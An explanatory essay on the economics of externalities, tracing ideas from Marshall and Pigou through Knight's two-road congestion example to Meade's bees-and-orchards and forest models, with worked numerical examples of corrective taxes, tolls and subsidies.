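# Externalities and private bargaining: Meade, Coase, Maskin and the economics of effects on others

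## What an externality is, in markets and in games

An externality is an effect that one person's or firm's choice has on someone else's payoff and that no price or contract covers. Factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's washing is a standard example of a harmful one. Orchard blossom that feeds a beekeeper's bees is a beneficial one if the beekeeper pays nothing for it. People who weigh only their own costs and gains tend to do too much of what harms others and too little of what helps them. Economists have proposed taxes, subsidies, regulation, new property rights and private agreements as remedies, but they disagree about which work and when.

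The idea of an externality is older than the word. In 1890 the Cambridge economist Alfred Marshall wrote of "external economies", meaning the savings a firm enjoys because its whole industry has grown. Later writers extended that phrase and its opposite, "external diseconomies", to helpful and harmful side effects in general. The noun "externality" dates only from the 1950s, and historians differ over who coined it. Lagueux, in *Learning from the debate on externalities*, credits Paul Samuelson, while Berta (2017), in *On the definition of externality as a missing market*, credits Francis Bator. As late as 1969, the theorist Kenneth Arrow opened *The Organization of Economic Activity* (Arrow, 1969) by complaining that he could find no clear general definition of it in the literature.

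### Payoffs that depend on other people's choices

The widest definition comes from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Let person i take an action a_i, such as an amount to produce or a road to drive on, and let a_-i stand for the list of everybody else's actions. Person i's payoff is then

u_i(a_i, a_-i).

In the widest sense, an externality exists whenever a change in someone else's action changes person i's payoff, u_i, while i's own action, a_i, stays the same.

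This definition is so broad that it covers almost every game. If nobody's payoff depended on anyone else's choice, there would be no game, only people making separate decisions. Berta quotes the Chicago economist George Stigler, who observed that in ordinary life, too, very few actions affect only the person who takes them: parents who educate their children well reduce crime for the whole community, and a senator who dresses shabbily annoys the rest of the Senate. My baker's decisions affect my breakfast, but as Lagueux remarks, it would be absurd to call the bread an externality, because I pay for it.

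One person's outcome can depend on another's choice without any loss. When two drivers meet in a narrow lane, each driver's safety depends on which side the other takes. If both keep left, they pass safely, and no tax or contract could improve on that.

Economists therefore usually add the condition that the effect must reach the other person without passing through a price or a contract. Arrow pointed out that when one person's consumption affects another's utility (economists' measure of how well off someone is), the market fails only if the two cannot trade the effect like any other good.

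Walter Heller and David Starrett, two students of Arrow's, wrote in 1976 that under the wide definition a barter economy would consist entirely of externalities, since what I get depends on how much you are willing to give up. In their view, only a competitive market, where everyone faces the same posted prices, separates people's choices from one another. Berta objects that someone offered a bad swap can refuse it, while someone living under a chimney can't refuse the smoke. Berta adds that if a negotiated exchange were itself an externality, bargaining would be both the problem and a remedy for it. This seems right, and it is why the definition includes "or contract". Once the factory and its neighbour have made a deal over the smoke, the externality is gone to the extent that the deal covers it, even if the smoke remains.

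The economist E. J. Mishan proposed a further, more doubtful restriction, which limits the term to unintended by-products. Someone who deliberately poisons a distillery's stream would then not be creating an externality. This fits ordinary speech, but the distillery's loss and the absence of a price are the same whatever the motive. A factory owner who made smoke only to be paid to stop would be creating an externality under the definition used here, but not under Mishan's.

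### Effects that work through prices

Suppose a large employer opens in a town and its workers start looking for flats. Rents rise, and tenants who have never dealt with the firm are worse off. This looks much like the harm from smoke, because the firm made a choice that hurt strangers and nobody compensates them.

In the early 1930s Jacob Viner separated the two cases. A *technological* effect changes what other people can produce with given inputs, or enjoy from given goods. A *pecuniary* effect changes only the prices at which they trade. Smoke is technological and the higher rent is pecuniary. Medema (2020) recounts in *“Exceptional and Unimportant”?* that Viner took his examples of harmful technological effects from grazing, hunting and fishing, where people use a scarce natural resource and pay no rent for it.

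*Joint surplus* helps explain why economists treat the rent differently. It is the sum of all parties' payoffs in money, before any payments between them. Counting those payments would not change the sum, because whatever one party pays, another receives. An outcome is *efficient* if it makes joint surplus as large as possible.

For example, the town might have 100 flats, all let at 500 a month. Ten newcomers arrive, the rent rises to 550, and ten of the old tenants leave because a flat is worth less than 550 to them. The 90 who stay each pay 50 more, or 4,500 in all, and the ten who leave lose at most 50 each, or at most 500 in all. The landlords collect an extra 50 on every flat, or 5,000 in all, which is at least as much as the tenants lose. The newcomers are no worse off, since they chose to rent at 550. Joint surplus has therefore not fallen, and ten flats have passed to people who value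 them more.

The same holds for any small price change in a competitive market. Let z_i be person i's net purchases of a good, positive for buyers and negative for sellers. When the price rises by a small amount dp, person i loses z_i × dp, which is a gain for a seller. Every unit bought is a unit sold, so the z_i add up to zero, and so do the gains and losses. People also change how much they trade, but each was already trading up to the point where one more unit was worth exactly its price, so a small adjustment makes them practically no better or worse off.

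From the 1920s to the 1940s, economists argued over whether an expanding industry imposes a cost on society when it drives up the price of its inputs. According to Lagueux, Howard Ellis and William Fellner gave the answer that prevailed. They argued that the higher price is extra income, or rent, for the owners of those inputs and uses up no resources.

In 1954 Tibor Scitovsky defined externalities in terms that general equilibrium theory (the study of all markets at once) still uses. The effects that prevent a competitive economy from being efficient are those of "direct interdependence", meaning interdependence that does not operate through the market. According to Medema, Scitovsky found four kinds. One consumer's satisfaction may depend on another's, as with envy. A producer's smoke or noise may bother consumers. A firm may profit from an invention that is free for anyone to use. And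 one firm's production may affect another's output, as with the orchard and the bees. Scitovsky thought only the first kind important, because regulations usually eliminated smoke and noise, patents took care of inventions, and examples of the last kind were few and mostly rural. His argument about smoke and inventions is weak, however, because a rule against smoke is a remedy for an externality, and the need for the rule suggests that the effect was serious.

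Pecuniary gains and losses, those that come through prices, cancel in money, but they cancel in welfare only if an extra unit of money is worth the same to those who gain and those who lose. If farmers cannot insure against a bad harvest, a change that raises the price of grain in bad years and lowers it in good ones brings them money when they need it most. It may leave both farmers and buyers better off over the years, because the price change serves as a substitute for the missing insurance. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) state this exception in their title, *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*. A contingent claim is a contract that pays out only if a stated event happens. Greenwald and Stiglitz went further in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, finding that when information is imperfect, there is almost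 always some tax that would make some people better off and nobody worse off. Pecuniary effects are therefore harmless in complete competitive markets, but real markets are often incomplete.

### The first welfare theorem

The first welfare theorem underlies all this. It uses a weaker notion of efficiency, named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that even a society of one dictator and many starving slaves can meet this definition. When people can pay each other freely and all count their payoffs in money, Pareto efficiency requires the same actions as maximum joint surplus, because if other actions gave a larger total, the gainers could compensate the losers and still keep something.

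In Arrow's statement the theorem rests on one assumption, which he labelled (M), for the universality of markets. It has two parts: a household's utility depends only on the goods that the household itself buys, and the production plans open to a firm do not depend on what anyone else decides. If (M) holds, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto-efficient. (In a competitive equilibrium everyone takes prices as given, and at those prices supply equals demand.)

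To prove this, suppose one household preferred another feasible allocation and no household liked it less. The household that prefers its new bundle of goods could not have afforded it at the equilibrium prices, or it would have bought it. Every other household's new bundle must cost at least what that household spent, since otherwise it could have afforded something slightly better. This step needs the mild condition that some small improvement is always possible, which Hammond calls local non-satiation. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than all the households' incomes combined. But those incomes equal the full value of the economy's resources plus the firms' profits, and the firms were already earning the largest profits they could at those prices. Nothing the economy can produce is worth more than that, so the other allocation was not feasible.

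An early step of the proof fails when there is smoke. A household may prefer the new allocation because the air is cleaner, even though the goods it buys cost no more than before. It could not have bought clean air earlier because nobody was selling any. This is why Arrow came to describe externalities as missing markets.

### The factory and its neighbour

A small example shows how much can be lost. A factory produces q units of output, from which its owner gains 12q − q². Each unit does 4 of damage to a neighbour, who loses 4q in total. Initially, no law, price or agreement covers the damage. The owner chooses the output that maximizes 12q − q², while the best output for the two together maximizes 12q − q² − 4q.

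| | Owner alone | Owner and neighbour together |
|---|---|---|
| Payoff to maximise | 12q − q² | 12q − q² − 4q |
| First-order condition | 12 − 2q = 0 | 12 − 2q − 4 = 0 |
| Output | q = 6 | q = 4 |
| Owner's gain | 36 | 32 |
| Neighbour's loss | 24 | 16 |
| Joint surplus | 12 | 16 |

The first-order condition gives the output at which a slight increase adds nothing to the payoff. The two conditions differ only by the 4 that each extra unit costs the neighbour. Counting in whole units leads to the same result. The fifth unit earns the owner 3 and the sixth earns 1, but each costs the neighbour 4, so together they reduce joint surplus by 4.

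The efficient output, q = 4, still causes the neighbour a loss of 16. Shutting the factory would prevent that loss but reduce joint surplus to zero. Efficiency in this sense does not determine who ought to bear the loss.

In game theory, a *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. The drivers who both keep left are in one, and they would be in another if both kept right. A *dominant strategy* is a choice that is best for a party whatever the others do. The drivers have none, since the best side for each depends on which side the other takes. The factory owner's dominant strategy is to produce 6.

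Suppose that the neighbour owns an identical factory and that each factory does the other's owner 4 of damage per unit of output. The first owner's payoff is then 12q₁ − q₁² − 4q₂, and the second's is the same with the subscripts swapped. The damage each owner suffers depends only on the other's output, so each still does best by producing 6. Each then gets 36 − 24 = 12. If both produced 4, each would get 32 − 16 = 16. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because producing 6 is each owner's dominant strategy but leaves both worse off than if both produced 4.

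In the single-factory example, cutting output from 6 to 4 would cost the owner 4 and save the neighbour 8, so some payment from neighbour to owner would leave both better off. Whether the parties capture this net gain of 4 by agreement depends on whether a price or contract can cover the damage at all, what each party knows about the other's costs and benefits, how many parties there are, and whether anyone can profit by threatening to do harm.

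## Pigou's case for taxes and Knight's case for ownership

English economists had noticed losses like the neighbour's long before they had a general theory of them. John Stuart Mill in 1848, and later the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick, collected cases in which people pursuing their own interests did not serve everyone else's. Sidgwick wrote of lighthouses, which help ships that nobody can conveniently charge, and of natural resources that people waste when anyone may use them freely. Medema notes that both men hesitated to recommend state action because they feared it might do more harm than the problems it was meant to fix. Marshall was a little bolder. McDonald (2013), in *Pigou, Knight, Diminishing Returns, and Optimal Pigouvian Congestion Tolls*, quotes his plan to tax goods whose costs rise as output grows and spend the money on a "bounty", or subsidy, for goods whose costs fall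 sharply.

Arthur Cecil Pigou, who took over Marshall's chair at Cambridge in 1908, used a single analysis for such cases. In *Pigou*, O'Donnell (1979) traces much of the analysis's substance to Sidgwick and its method to Marshall. Sidgwick had compared totals, asking for instance whether land yields more utility when owned privately or in common, whereas Pigou asked what one more unit of resources would add, and to whom.

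### Private and social net product

Pigou wanted to know what makes the "national dividend", roughly the value of everything a country produces, as large as possible. The *marginal social net product* of resources in some use is what one more unit of them adds to output, whoever receives it. The *marginal private net product* is the part that goes, before any sale, to the person who invested that unit. If sparks from a railway engine burn nearby woods and the railway pays nothing, the burnt timber reduces the social net product of running trains but not the private one.

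Suppose a unit of labour adds 10 to the national dividend in one trade and 7 in another. Moving a unit from the second trade to the first adds 3, and such gains run out only when the two values are equal. Pigou's test of a good allocation in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920, fourth edition 1932) is therefore that the values of the marginal *social* net products should be the same everywhere. Investors move resources from low returns to high ones, but they compare private returns. Self-interest therefore equalises the values of marginal private net products, which brings about the best allocation when private and social net products coincide but not when they differ.

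In the factory example, the owner's net gain from one more unit is 12 − 2q, where q is output, and society's net gain is 8 − 2q. At the owner's chosen output of 6, the owner's net gain from one more unit is zero and society's is −4.

In *The Economics of Welfare*, Pigou sorted the divergences between private and social net product by who receives the part of the product that the investor does not. The recipients may be owners of the land or equipment that the investor rents, people outside the trade, or other producers of the same good.

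A tenant farmer may not invest in improvements that outlast the lease. Suppose drains cost 100 and add 30 a year to a farm's yield for five years. A tenant with two years left on the lease would get back only 60 and would not lay them, although the farm would gain 150. If the landlord promises to pay the tenant 90 on departure for the remaining three years, the tenant has a reason to go ahead. British laws required such compensation, but Pigou found them imperfect. A tenant could claim the money only by leaving the farm, so a landlord could raise the rent because of the tenant's own improvements and count on the tenant's reluctance to move. Pigou concluded that the gap between the investor's return and the full return closes completely only if the person who invests in the land also owns it, though small farmers who owned their land would often struggle to raise the capital.

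Most of the cases that economists now call externalities involve effects on people outside the trade. Private parks freshen the air of a neighbourhood, lamps at house doors light the street, and scientific research leads to discoveries that its backers cannot sell. Other effects are harmful, as when a factory in a residential quarter spoils the sites around it or motor cars wear out roads. Pigou thought contracts could help with problems between landlord and tenant, because the two already deal with each other. He argued that contracts could not do the same for outsiders, such as a neighbour whose washing a factory dirties, because they are not parties to the contract.

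This is true, but it does not rule out a separate contract between the factory and the neighbour. Pigou's only argument against that possibility was the "technical difficulty" of exacting payment or enforcing compensation, and Medema observes that Pigou said little about where the difficulty came from. One of Pigou's own examples suggests that it is not universal. When one occupier preserves game and the rabbits overrun the land next door, the neighbour normally bears the loss. But Pigou noted that if the two are landlord and tenant, they can allow for the rabbits in the rent.

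### Taxes and bounties

Pigou thought private contracts could not deal with such cases, so he turned to the state, which could discourage harmful investments with taxes and encourage helpful ones with bounties. His examples were the special taxes on alcohol and the British petrol duty, which helped pay for the roads that motorists wore out. He also cited Marshall's suggestion that anyone building a house in an already crowded district should help pay for free playgrounds.

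A *corrective tax* is a charge per unit equal to the marginal harm to others at the efficient level of output. For the factory it is 4. The owner then maximises 12q − q² − 4q, which is also joint surplus, and produces 4 units instead of 6. The owner gains 32 from these units before tax, pays 16 to the treasury and keeps 16. The neighbour loses 16, which is 8 less than before the tax was introduced, but receives no compensation unless the government hands over some of the revenue. Joint surplus, including the treasury's revenue, is 16, the maximum possible.

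A bounty can have the same effect on output. If the government pays the owner 4 for every unit by which output falls short of 6, the owner again produces 4 units and ends up with 32 + 8 = 40. Pigou listed smoke among the beneficial cases because he treated it as too little investment in smoke prevention. With a fixed number of factories, the choice between tax and bounty affects who pays but not how much smoke there is.

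The tax was easy to find because each unit did the same damage. Suppose instead that q units cost the neighbour q²/2 in all, so that one more unit costs about q. An inspector who visited the untaxed factory would find it producing 6 units and doing marginal damage of 6. But a tax of 6 would cut output to 3, which is too low. Output is efficient when marginal profit equals marginal damage, or 12 − 2q = q, which gives 4 units and a tax of 4. Joint surplus is 18 without a tax, 22.5 with a tax of 6 and 24 with a tax of 4. To set the right tax, the government has to know the owner's profits as well as the neighbour's losses.

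Pigou did not think taxes and bounties would always be enough. In crowded towns, where every building affects many others, he wanted authorities to control heights and densities directly. He wrote that expecting a well-planned town from builders acting independently was like expecting a good picture from a different artist painting each square inch. In the chapter *Public Control of Monopoly*, he restricted taxes and bounties to industries where firms compete.

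Pigou did not assume that governments would use these powers well. He wrote that a divergence between private and social net product gave only a "prima facie case" for intervention, because public authorities are liable to ignorance, pressure from organised groups and corruption. He saw no use in comparing real markets with the best adjustment that economists "in their studies can imagine". But he thought English government had become more honest and capable over the previous century, and that expert commissions could escape some electoral pressure. Medema (2006), in *Pigou's "Prima Facie Case"*, finds the same attitude in a lecture published in 1935, where Pigou asks how much the state should do, and in which fields, rather than whether it should act at all.

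### The two roads

Pigou had the most trouble with effects on other producers of the same good. In 1912 he had argued that a competitive industry with rising costs produces too much even when it does no direct harm to anyone. The American economist Allyn Young replied in a review the following year, much as Ellis and Fellner would later, that higher land prices are only a transfer to landowners. Pigou accepted this point about input prices, but he thought that real costs could also rise, because a larger output might force producers to combine land, labour and capital in less efficient proportions. In the first edition of *The Economics of Welfare* he illustrated the general claim with two roads between the same two places. He wrote that if drivers choose freely between them, moving a few carts from one road to the other may make travel much easier for those left behind and hardly affect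 the rest. A suitable tax on the overcrowded road would bring that about.

Frank Knight, later a founder of the Chicago school of economics, took up the roads in 1924. Suppose that 1,000 drivers make the trip each day. The broad road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road is faster but fills up, and with x drivers on it the trip takes 20 + x/20 minutes. Drivers keep switching to the narrow road as long as it is quicker, so they stop when

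20 + x/20 = 60, or x = 800.

Every trip on either road then takes 60 minutes, so the drivers spend 60,000 minutes in all, the same as if the narrow road did not exist.

Each driver who joins it delays every other driver there by a twentieth of a minute. With 800 on the road this adds up to about 40 minutes of other people's time, which the newcomer has no reason to consider. Total travel time for all 1,000 drivers is

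x(20 + x/20) + 60(1,000 − x) = 60,000 − 40x + x²/20,

and it is smallest when −40 + x/10 = 0, or x = 400. The narrow road then takes 40 minutes. Its 400 drivers spend 16,000 minutes and the other 600 spend 36,000, which makes 52,000.

A toll can bring about this division. With 400 drivers on the narrow road, one more adds a total of 20 minutes to the others' journeys, so the corrective toll is the money equivalent of 20 minutes. Drivers then face 40 minutes plus the toll on the narrow road or 60 minutes on the broad road, so nobody wants to switch. This is Pigou's remedy. Knight did not dispute that it would work, but he argued that it was unnecessary. In *Some Fallacies in the Interpretation of Social Cost*, Knight (1924) held that a private owner earns the most from a scarce natural opportunity by charging the rent that limits use to the socially best level.

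The table gives the results of four possible tolls, counted in minutes of a driver's time.

| Toll | Drivers on the narrow road | Minutes per trip there | Total travel time | Toll revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 60 | 60,000 | 0 |
| 10 | 600 | 50 | 54,000 | 6,000 |
| 20 | 400 | 40 | 52,000 | 8,000 |
| 30 | 200 | 30 | 54,000 | 6,000 |

In every row, travel time and revenue add up to 60,000, because drivers will pay for the narrow road exactly what it saves them. The toll is therefore 60 − (20 + x/20) = 40 − x/20, and the revenue is 40x − x²/20, which is also the total time saved compared with sending everyone along the broad road. Salant and Seegert (2015), in *Private Access Fees and Congestion*, explain that the drivers together give up the same total of time and money whatever the toll, so an owner who maximises revenue also maximises the sum of everyone's payoffs. The drivers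 gain nothing, since each still gives up 60 minutes in time or money, and the whole saving of 8,000 goes to the owner. If a government charged the toll, it could give the money back.

Knight concluded that the problem on the narrow road was the lack of an owner, not a failure of competition. Pigou dropped the two roads from the second edition of his book and conceded in 1924 that Young's criticism was "substantially valid" for long-run problems. In 1943 Ellis and Fellner declared that Knight had proved the argument about the roads fallacious. McDonald argues more convincingly that the passage about the carts is correct when read alone, because congestion is a real external diseconomy, but that for the same reason it could not illustrate a claim about industries without external diseconomies. Pigou gave up the sound example along with the unsound thesis he had used it to illustrate. Most roads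 also had no private owner to collect a toll.

### What the owner's toll depends on

Knight's result depends on the free broad road, which determines what drivers will pay to use the narrow one and must be good enough that some drivers still choose it. Suppose the broad road fills up too, taking 50 + y/20 minutes with y drivers on it, and all 1,000 drivers must travel. With no tolls, 800 again choose the narrow road and everyone takes 60 minutes. The best division is now 650 drivers on the narrow road and 350 on the broad one, for a total of 57,750 minutes. Tolls of 32.5 on the narrow road and 17.5 on the broad one would produce this division.

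When each road has its own owner, an owner who raises the toll pushes drivers onto the other road and slows it down. The remaining customers then have a worse alternative and are more willing to pay. In the Nash equilibrium, the owner of the narrow road charges 60 and attracts 600 drivers, while the owner of the broad road charges 40 and attracts 400. The drivers spend a total of 58,000 minutes on the road, which achieves most, but not all, of the possible time saving. Each driver now bears 110 minutes in time and toll combined, compared with 60 when the roads were free.

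Earlier critics had tested Knight's idea with two crowded roads but allowed a toll on only one. Salant and Seegert gave each road an owner and found that the outcome is still generally inefficient, except in special cases such as two identical roads. The outcome approaches efficiency when there are very many drivers and competing roads. Knight had referred to "competitive conditions", so he may not have thought that ownership alone was enough.

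The drivers must also be alike for the owner to choose the efficient toll. Suppose that on the original two roads, 100 drivers value a minute at 3 and the other 900 value it at 1. The efficient number on the narrow road is then 300, the 100 in a hurry and 200 others. Each saves 25 minutes, which is worth 7,500 to the first group and 5,000 to the second, or 12,500 in all. A toll of 25 would produce this outcome and raise 7,500. But the owner can make more by charging 105. Only the hurried drivers then pay, and each saves 35 minutes, worth exactly 105. Revenue rises to 10,500, but the total gain falls to the same amount. The higher toll lets the owner collect the benefit that the hurried drivers would keep at a toll of 25, but it also makes the other 200 leave the narrow road.

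Finally, the owner must be able to keep out people who do not pay. This is easy on a narrow road, where a gate is enough, but much harder with a fishery or the air over a town.

### Paying for the air

Later writers nevertheless extended Knight's idea to such resources. In 1935 the Cambridge economist Richard Kahn attributed smoke damage to an "imperfection of the pricing system", because factories do not pay for the air they use. In an ideal world, Kahn wrote, each factory would pay for the harm its smoke did and would emit the ideal quantity of smoke. Ellis and Fellner argued more generally in 1943 that people treat some scarce goods as if they were free because of a "divorce of scarcity from effective ownership". The ownership has to be effective because a legal title to clean air is worth little to someone who cannot detect the smoke or make its source pay.

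Even effective ownership may not produce the right price. Suppose the neighbour owns the air and can charge the factory for each unit of output. At a price of 4 the factory would produce the efficient 4 units, but the neighbour would only break even. The neighbour does better at a price of 8, when the factory produces 2 units, pays 16 and causes damage of 8. The neighbour then gains 8 and the factory owner keeps 20 − 16 = 4. Their joint surplus is 12, the same as when the factory smoked for free, but output is now too low instead of too high. The owner of the narrow road could not raise the price like this because the broad road was always open, but the factory has no other air to use. The two could still reach a joint surplus of 16 by agreeing on the quantity of output as well as the payment, but that would be a bargain between them, not the impersonal market price Kahn had in mind.

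### Thirty years of near silence

Medema searched the literature for economists who developed Pigou's case for corrective taxes and found very few, although textbooks often describe a doctrine that Pigou founded and his followers built up until Ronald Coase attacked it in 1960. Between 1920 and the mid-1950s, journals carried almost nothing on Pigou's tenancy and third-party cases. Economists argued at length about rising and falling costs, and mentioned smoke mainly in passing. The leading books on welfare economics also gave external effects little attention. Abba Lerner's *The Economics of Control* (1944) left them out altogether, and Melvin Reder in 1947 described a factory whose smoke dirties a laundry's washing, then assumed such effects away.

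A few economists complained. James Meade, reviewing Lerner's book in 1945, pointed out that firms do not pay for the damage their smoke does, and saw in this area "a whole range of effects demanding State control". In 1952 William Baumol accused the profession of treating external effects as "freakish exceptions", and suspected that this suited defenders of the existing order. When theorists returned to the subject in the 1950s, beginning with Meade's formal model of 1952, they mostly asked which conditions for an efficient competitive equilibrium would fail, and gave little attention to what should be done about smoke.

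Transport economics was a partial exception. In 1954 A. A. Walters revived the two-road example to argue for congestion charges, and suggested a special licence for driving in central London between 8 a.m. and 6 p.m. London adopted almost exactly this kind of charge in 2003. McDonald thinks a widely used collection of readings, which reprinted Knight's article against Pigou's tax in 1952, may have contributed to the revival.

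Pollution charges have a similar history. *A History of Pricing Pollution* (Banzhaf 2020) examines the specialists who first worked out such charges in detail in the 1960s, above all Allen Kneese, who proposed "effluent charges" on waste discharged into rivers. They rarely cited Pigou on the subject, and the name "Pigouvian" for such taxes became common only in the 1970s. Missing citations are by themselves weak evidence that Pigou did not influence the specialists, because people do not cite what they take for granted, and Kneese remarked in 1964 that economists had "long held" that taxes could counteract such spillovers. But Banzhaf also traces their arguments to American research on land, water and common resources, which offered separate reasons for putting a price on access.

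Coase (1960) opened *The Problem of Social Cost* with the example of a smoking factory and complained that economists usually analysed it as a divergence between private and social product. According to Medema, the article also introduced the term "Pigovian tradition" to the theory of externalities. The tradition was therefore largely a later construction, although the idea of a corrective tax was real and may have survived in teaching and conversation. By 1965 the economist Stanislaw Wellisz summed up the tradition as the claim that something should be done to equalise private and social costs whenever they diverge, whereas Pigou had first asked whether the state was fit to do it.

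## Meade's model of bees, orchards and forests

In 1945 James Meade complained that Abba Lerner's book ignored smoke and also effects between households. For example, people who improve the look of their houses please their neighbours, but nobody pays them for it. Medema quotes Meade as saying that Lerner had neglected "a basic, if not the basic, problem of the welfare economist".

Meade returned to the problem seven years later, through his work on international trade. Atkinson and Weale (2000), in *James Edward Meade*, describe a career divided between government and universities. Meade helped plan a postwar trade organisation, headed the Economic Section of the British Cabinet Office, and became a professor at the London School of Economics in 1947. His work on externalities came out of a large study of trade and development for the Royal Institute of International Affairs. External economies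 mattered in that field because a country that leaves its industries to world prices may end up with too little of an industry that helps other industries. To correct this, a government has to know what kind of help the industry gives and who should pay for it.

Meade (1952), in *External economies and diseconomies in a competitive situation*, studied two industries made up of many small firms that take prices as given. One industry's output affects how much the other can produce. Meade distinguished two ways this could happen, an "unpaid factor" and the creation of "atmosphere", and argued that they require different taxes and subsidies.

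### The unpaid factor

Bees feed on apple blossom. Let x₁ be the output of honey, l₁ and c₁ the labour and capital that beekeepers use, and x₂ the output of apples, which stands in for the amount of blossom. Then

x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁, x₂).

This function has constant returns to scale in its three inputs, so doubling all of them doubles the honey. But beekeepers who double only their own labour and capital get less than twice the honey, because twice as many bees share the same blossom. Apple growers who double their inputs get twice the apples and also increase the honey harvest. Returns are therefore constant for the two industries together but not for each one separately.

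For a worked example, leave out capital and let

H₁ = l₁^0.6 × x₂^0.4.

The exponents are elasticities, so 1 per cent more labour yields about 0.6 per cent more honey, and 1 per cent more blossom about 0.4 per cent more. In the passage that Econlib reprints from the paper, Meade considers an expansion of 10 per cent. With these exponents, beekeepers who expand by 10 per cent get only 5.9 per cent more honey if they expand alone, but the full 10 per cent if the orchards grow by 10 per cent too.

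Suppose a region has 200 workers, each earning a wage of 1 by keeping bees or growing apples. Each apple worker grows one unit of apples. Residents always spend half their income on honey and half on apples, so each industry has revenue of 100. Anyone may start keeping bees, and each beekeeper's share of the honey equals their share of the hives. New beekeepers keep entering as long as average revenue per beekeeping worker exceeds the wage, so eventually all 100 of honey revenue goes to wages. The region then has 100 workers in each industry and produces 100 units of each good.

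The hundredth worker with bees produces honey worth 1, but 0.4 of this comes from nectar that other people's bees would have collected, so the worker's marginal social product is only 0.6. A worker in the orchards earns 1 but adds 1.4 to the region's output, because the apples are worth 1 and the extra blossom yields another 0.4 of honey. Moving one worker from the hives to the orchards would therefore increase the value of output by 0.8.

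Meade proposed taxing the beekeepers and subsidising the apple growers. A 40 per cent tax on honey sales removes the part of each beekeeper's income that comes from free blossom, and the subsidy pays the growers for supplying it.

| | No tax or subsidy | Tax and subsidy |
|---|---|---|
| Honey sales | 100 | 100 |
| Tax on beekeepers | 0 | 40 |
| Workers with bees | 100 | 60 |
| Apple sales | 100 | 100 |
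| Subsidy to growers | 0 | 40 |
| Workers in orchards | 100 | 140 |
| Units of honey | 100 | 84.2 |
| Units of apples | 100 | 140 |

Honey output falls by about 16 per cent and apple output rises by 40 per cent. For residents who divide their spending equally between honey and apples, the change is as good as having 8.6 per cent more of both. The tax raises exactly what the subsidy costs.

### Should beekeepers pay?

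Taxing beekeepers may seem odd, since they harm nobody outside their trade. Economists later disputed whether the remedy needed a tax as well as a subsidy. Medema cites Baumol's *On Taxation and the Control of Externalities* (1972) as part of this dispute, and Gould asked in the subtitle of *Meade on External Economies* (1973) whether governments should tax the beneficiaries.

In the example, the answer depends on how beekeepers come to share the nectar. The growers help the beekeepers, but each beekeeper leaves less nectar for the others, much as each driver on Knight's narrow road slowed the others. *A Survey of the Economic Theory of Pollution* (Bolwig 1971) distinguishes effects between industries from effects within one, such as fishing boats that reduce each other's catch. Meade's example involves both kinds of externality, and a subsidy to orchards addresses only the one between industries.

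Suppose the government pays growers for their blossom but raises the money by charging every resident the same amount. Workers still take up beekeeping until wages use up all the honey revenue, so 83 keep bees instead of the efficient 60. Doubling the subsidy to 80 would bring the number down to 60, but only because the region has no other industries. If workers could also make furniture, for example, no apple subsidy could correct the number of beekeepers relative to furniture makers.

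Suppose instead that each beekeeper has the sole right to a fixed patch of blossom. A beekeeper who hires another worker then takes no nectar from anyone else, and will hire only as long as the worker adds at least 1 to honey revenue. Out of sales of 100, beekeepers pay 60 in wages and keep 40 as income from their patches. The subsidy of 40 is now enough to put 140 workers in the orchards. The outcome is equally efficient whether beekeepers or other residents pay for the subsidy, provided that the tax does not change anyone's choices.

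A later exchange about pollution concerned the same point. In their 1975 book on environmental policy, Baumol and Wallace Oates argued that recipients should pay for a beneficial effect if it is *depletable*, meaning that what one person takes is no longer there for others. Freeman (1984), in *Depletable Externalities and Pigouvian Taxation*, rejected this test, arguing that a price for recipients is useful only if they can choose how much they take. Acid rain is depletable, because sulphur that falls on one person's land cannot fall on another's, but no landowner chooses how much to receive, so paying or charging landowners by the amount would not change what they do. Freeman did not discuss bees, but by this test Meade was right to tax beekeepers who decide how many hives to bring to a shared orchard.

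### When bees pollinate the trees

Meade also considered the case in which bees fertilise the apple blossom while they feed. Each industry then supplies the other with an unpaid factor:

x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁, x₂) and x₂ = H₂(l₂, c₂, x₁).

The honey function stays the same, but apples now depend equally on labour and pollination, so that H₂ = l₂^0.5 × x₁^0.5. Consumers still spend 100 on each good. Charging beekeepers 40 for nectar and growers 50 for pollination would be too little in both cases, because more blossom means more honey, and the additional bees also pollinate more apples.

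Let V₁ be the full value of the honey industry's output, including pollination, and V₂ the full value of the apple industry's output, including nectar. Then

V₁ = 100 + 0.5V₂ and V₂ = 100 + 0.4V₁,

which gives V₁ = 187.5 and V₂ = 175. Beekeepers should pay 0.4 × 187.5 = 75 for nectar, and growers should pay 0.5 × 175 = 87.5 for pollination. The growers therefore owe the beekeepers 12.5 on balance. The best division is 112.5 workers with the bees and 87.5 in the orchards (half a worker being someone who divides the day).

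Without pollination, all the money went from beekeepers to growers. The direction of payment thus depends on how strong the two effects are. If both elasticities were 0.4, neither industry would owe a net payment, and the untaxed division of 100 workers to each industry would already be efficient. The budget balances in every case because each industry pays the other for the benefit it receives.

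### Atmosphere

Meade's second example was a region where planting forests brings more rain to the wheat fields. Let x₁ now be wheat and x₂ timber. The model becomes

x₁ = H₁(l₁, c₁) × A(x₂),

where A is the *atmosphere* that the forests create. H₁ has constant returns in labour and capital. If wheat growers double both while the forests stay the same, they harvest twice as much wheat, because rain on one field does not leave less for the next. But if the forests double as well, the wheat harvest more than doubles. Returns are now constant for each industry but increasing for society.

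Suppose that 1 per cent more timber raises the wheat harvest by about 0.2 per cent, so that A = x₂^0.2. Suppose again that there is no capital, that one worker produces one unit of timber, and that the residents divide their spending equally between the two goods. This region has 220 workers, each earning 1. With no tax or subsidy, 110 grow wheat and 110 grow timber.

Wheat workers now earn their marginal social product, because an additional worker takes no rain from the others. Only the foresters earn less than they contribute. At the efficient division, 100 workers grow wheat and 120 grow timber. Wheat sales are 100, of which the forests contribute 20. Timber sales are also 100, so the foresters need a subsidy of 20 to cover their wages.

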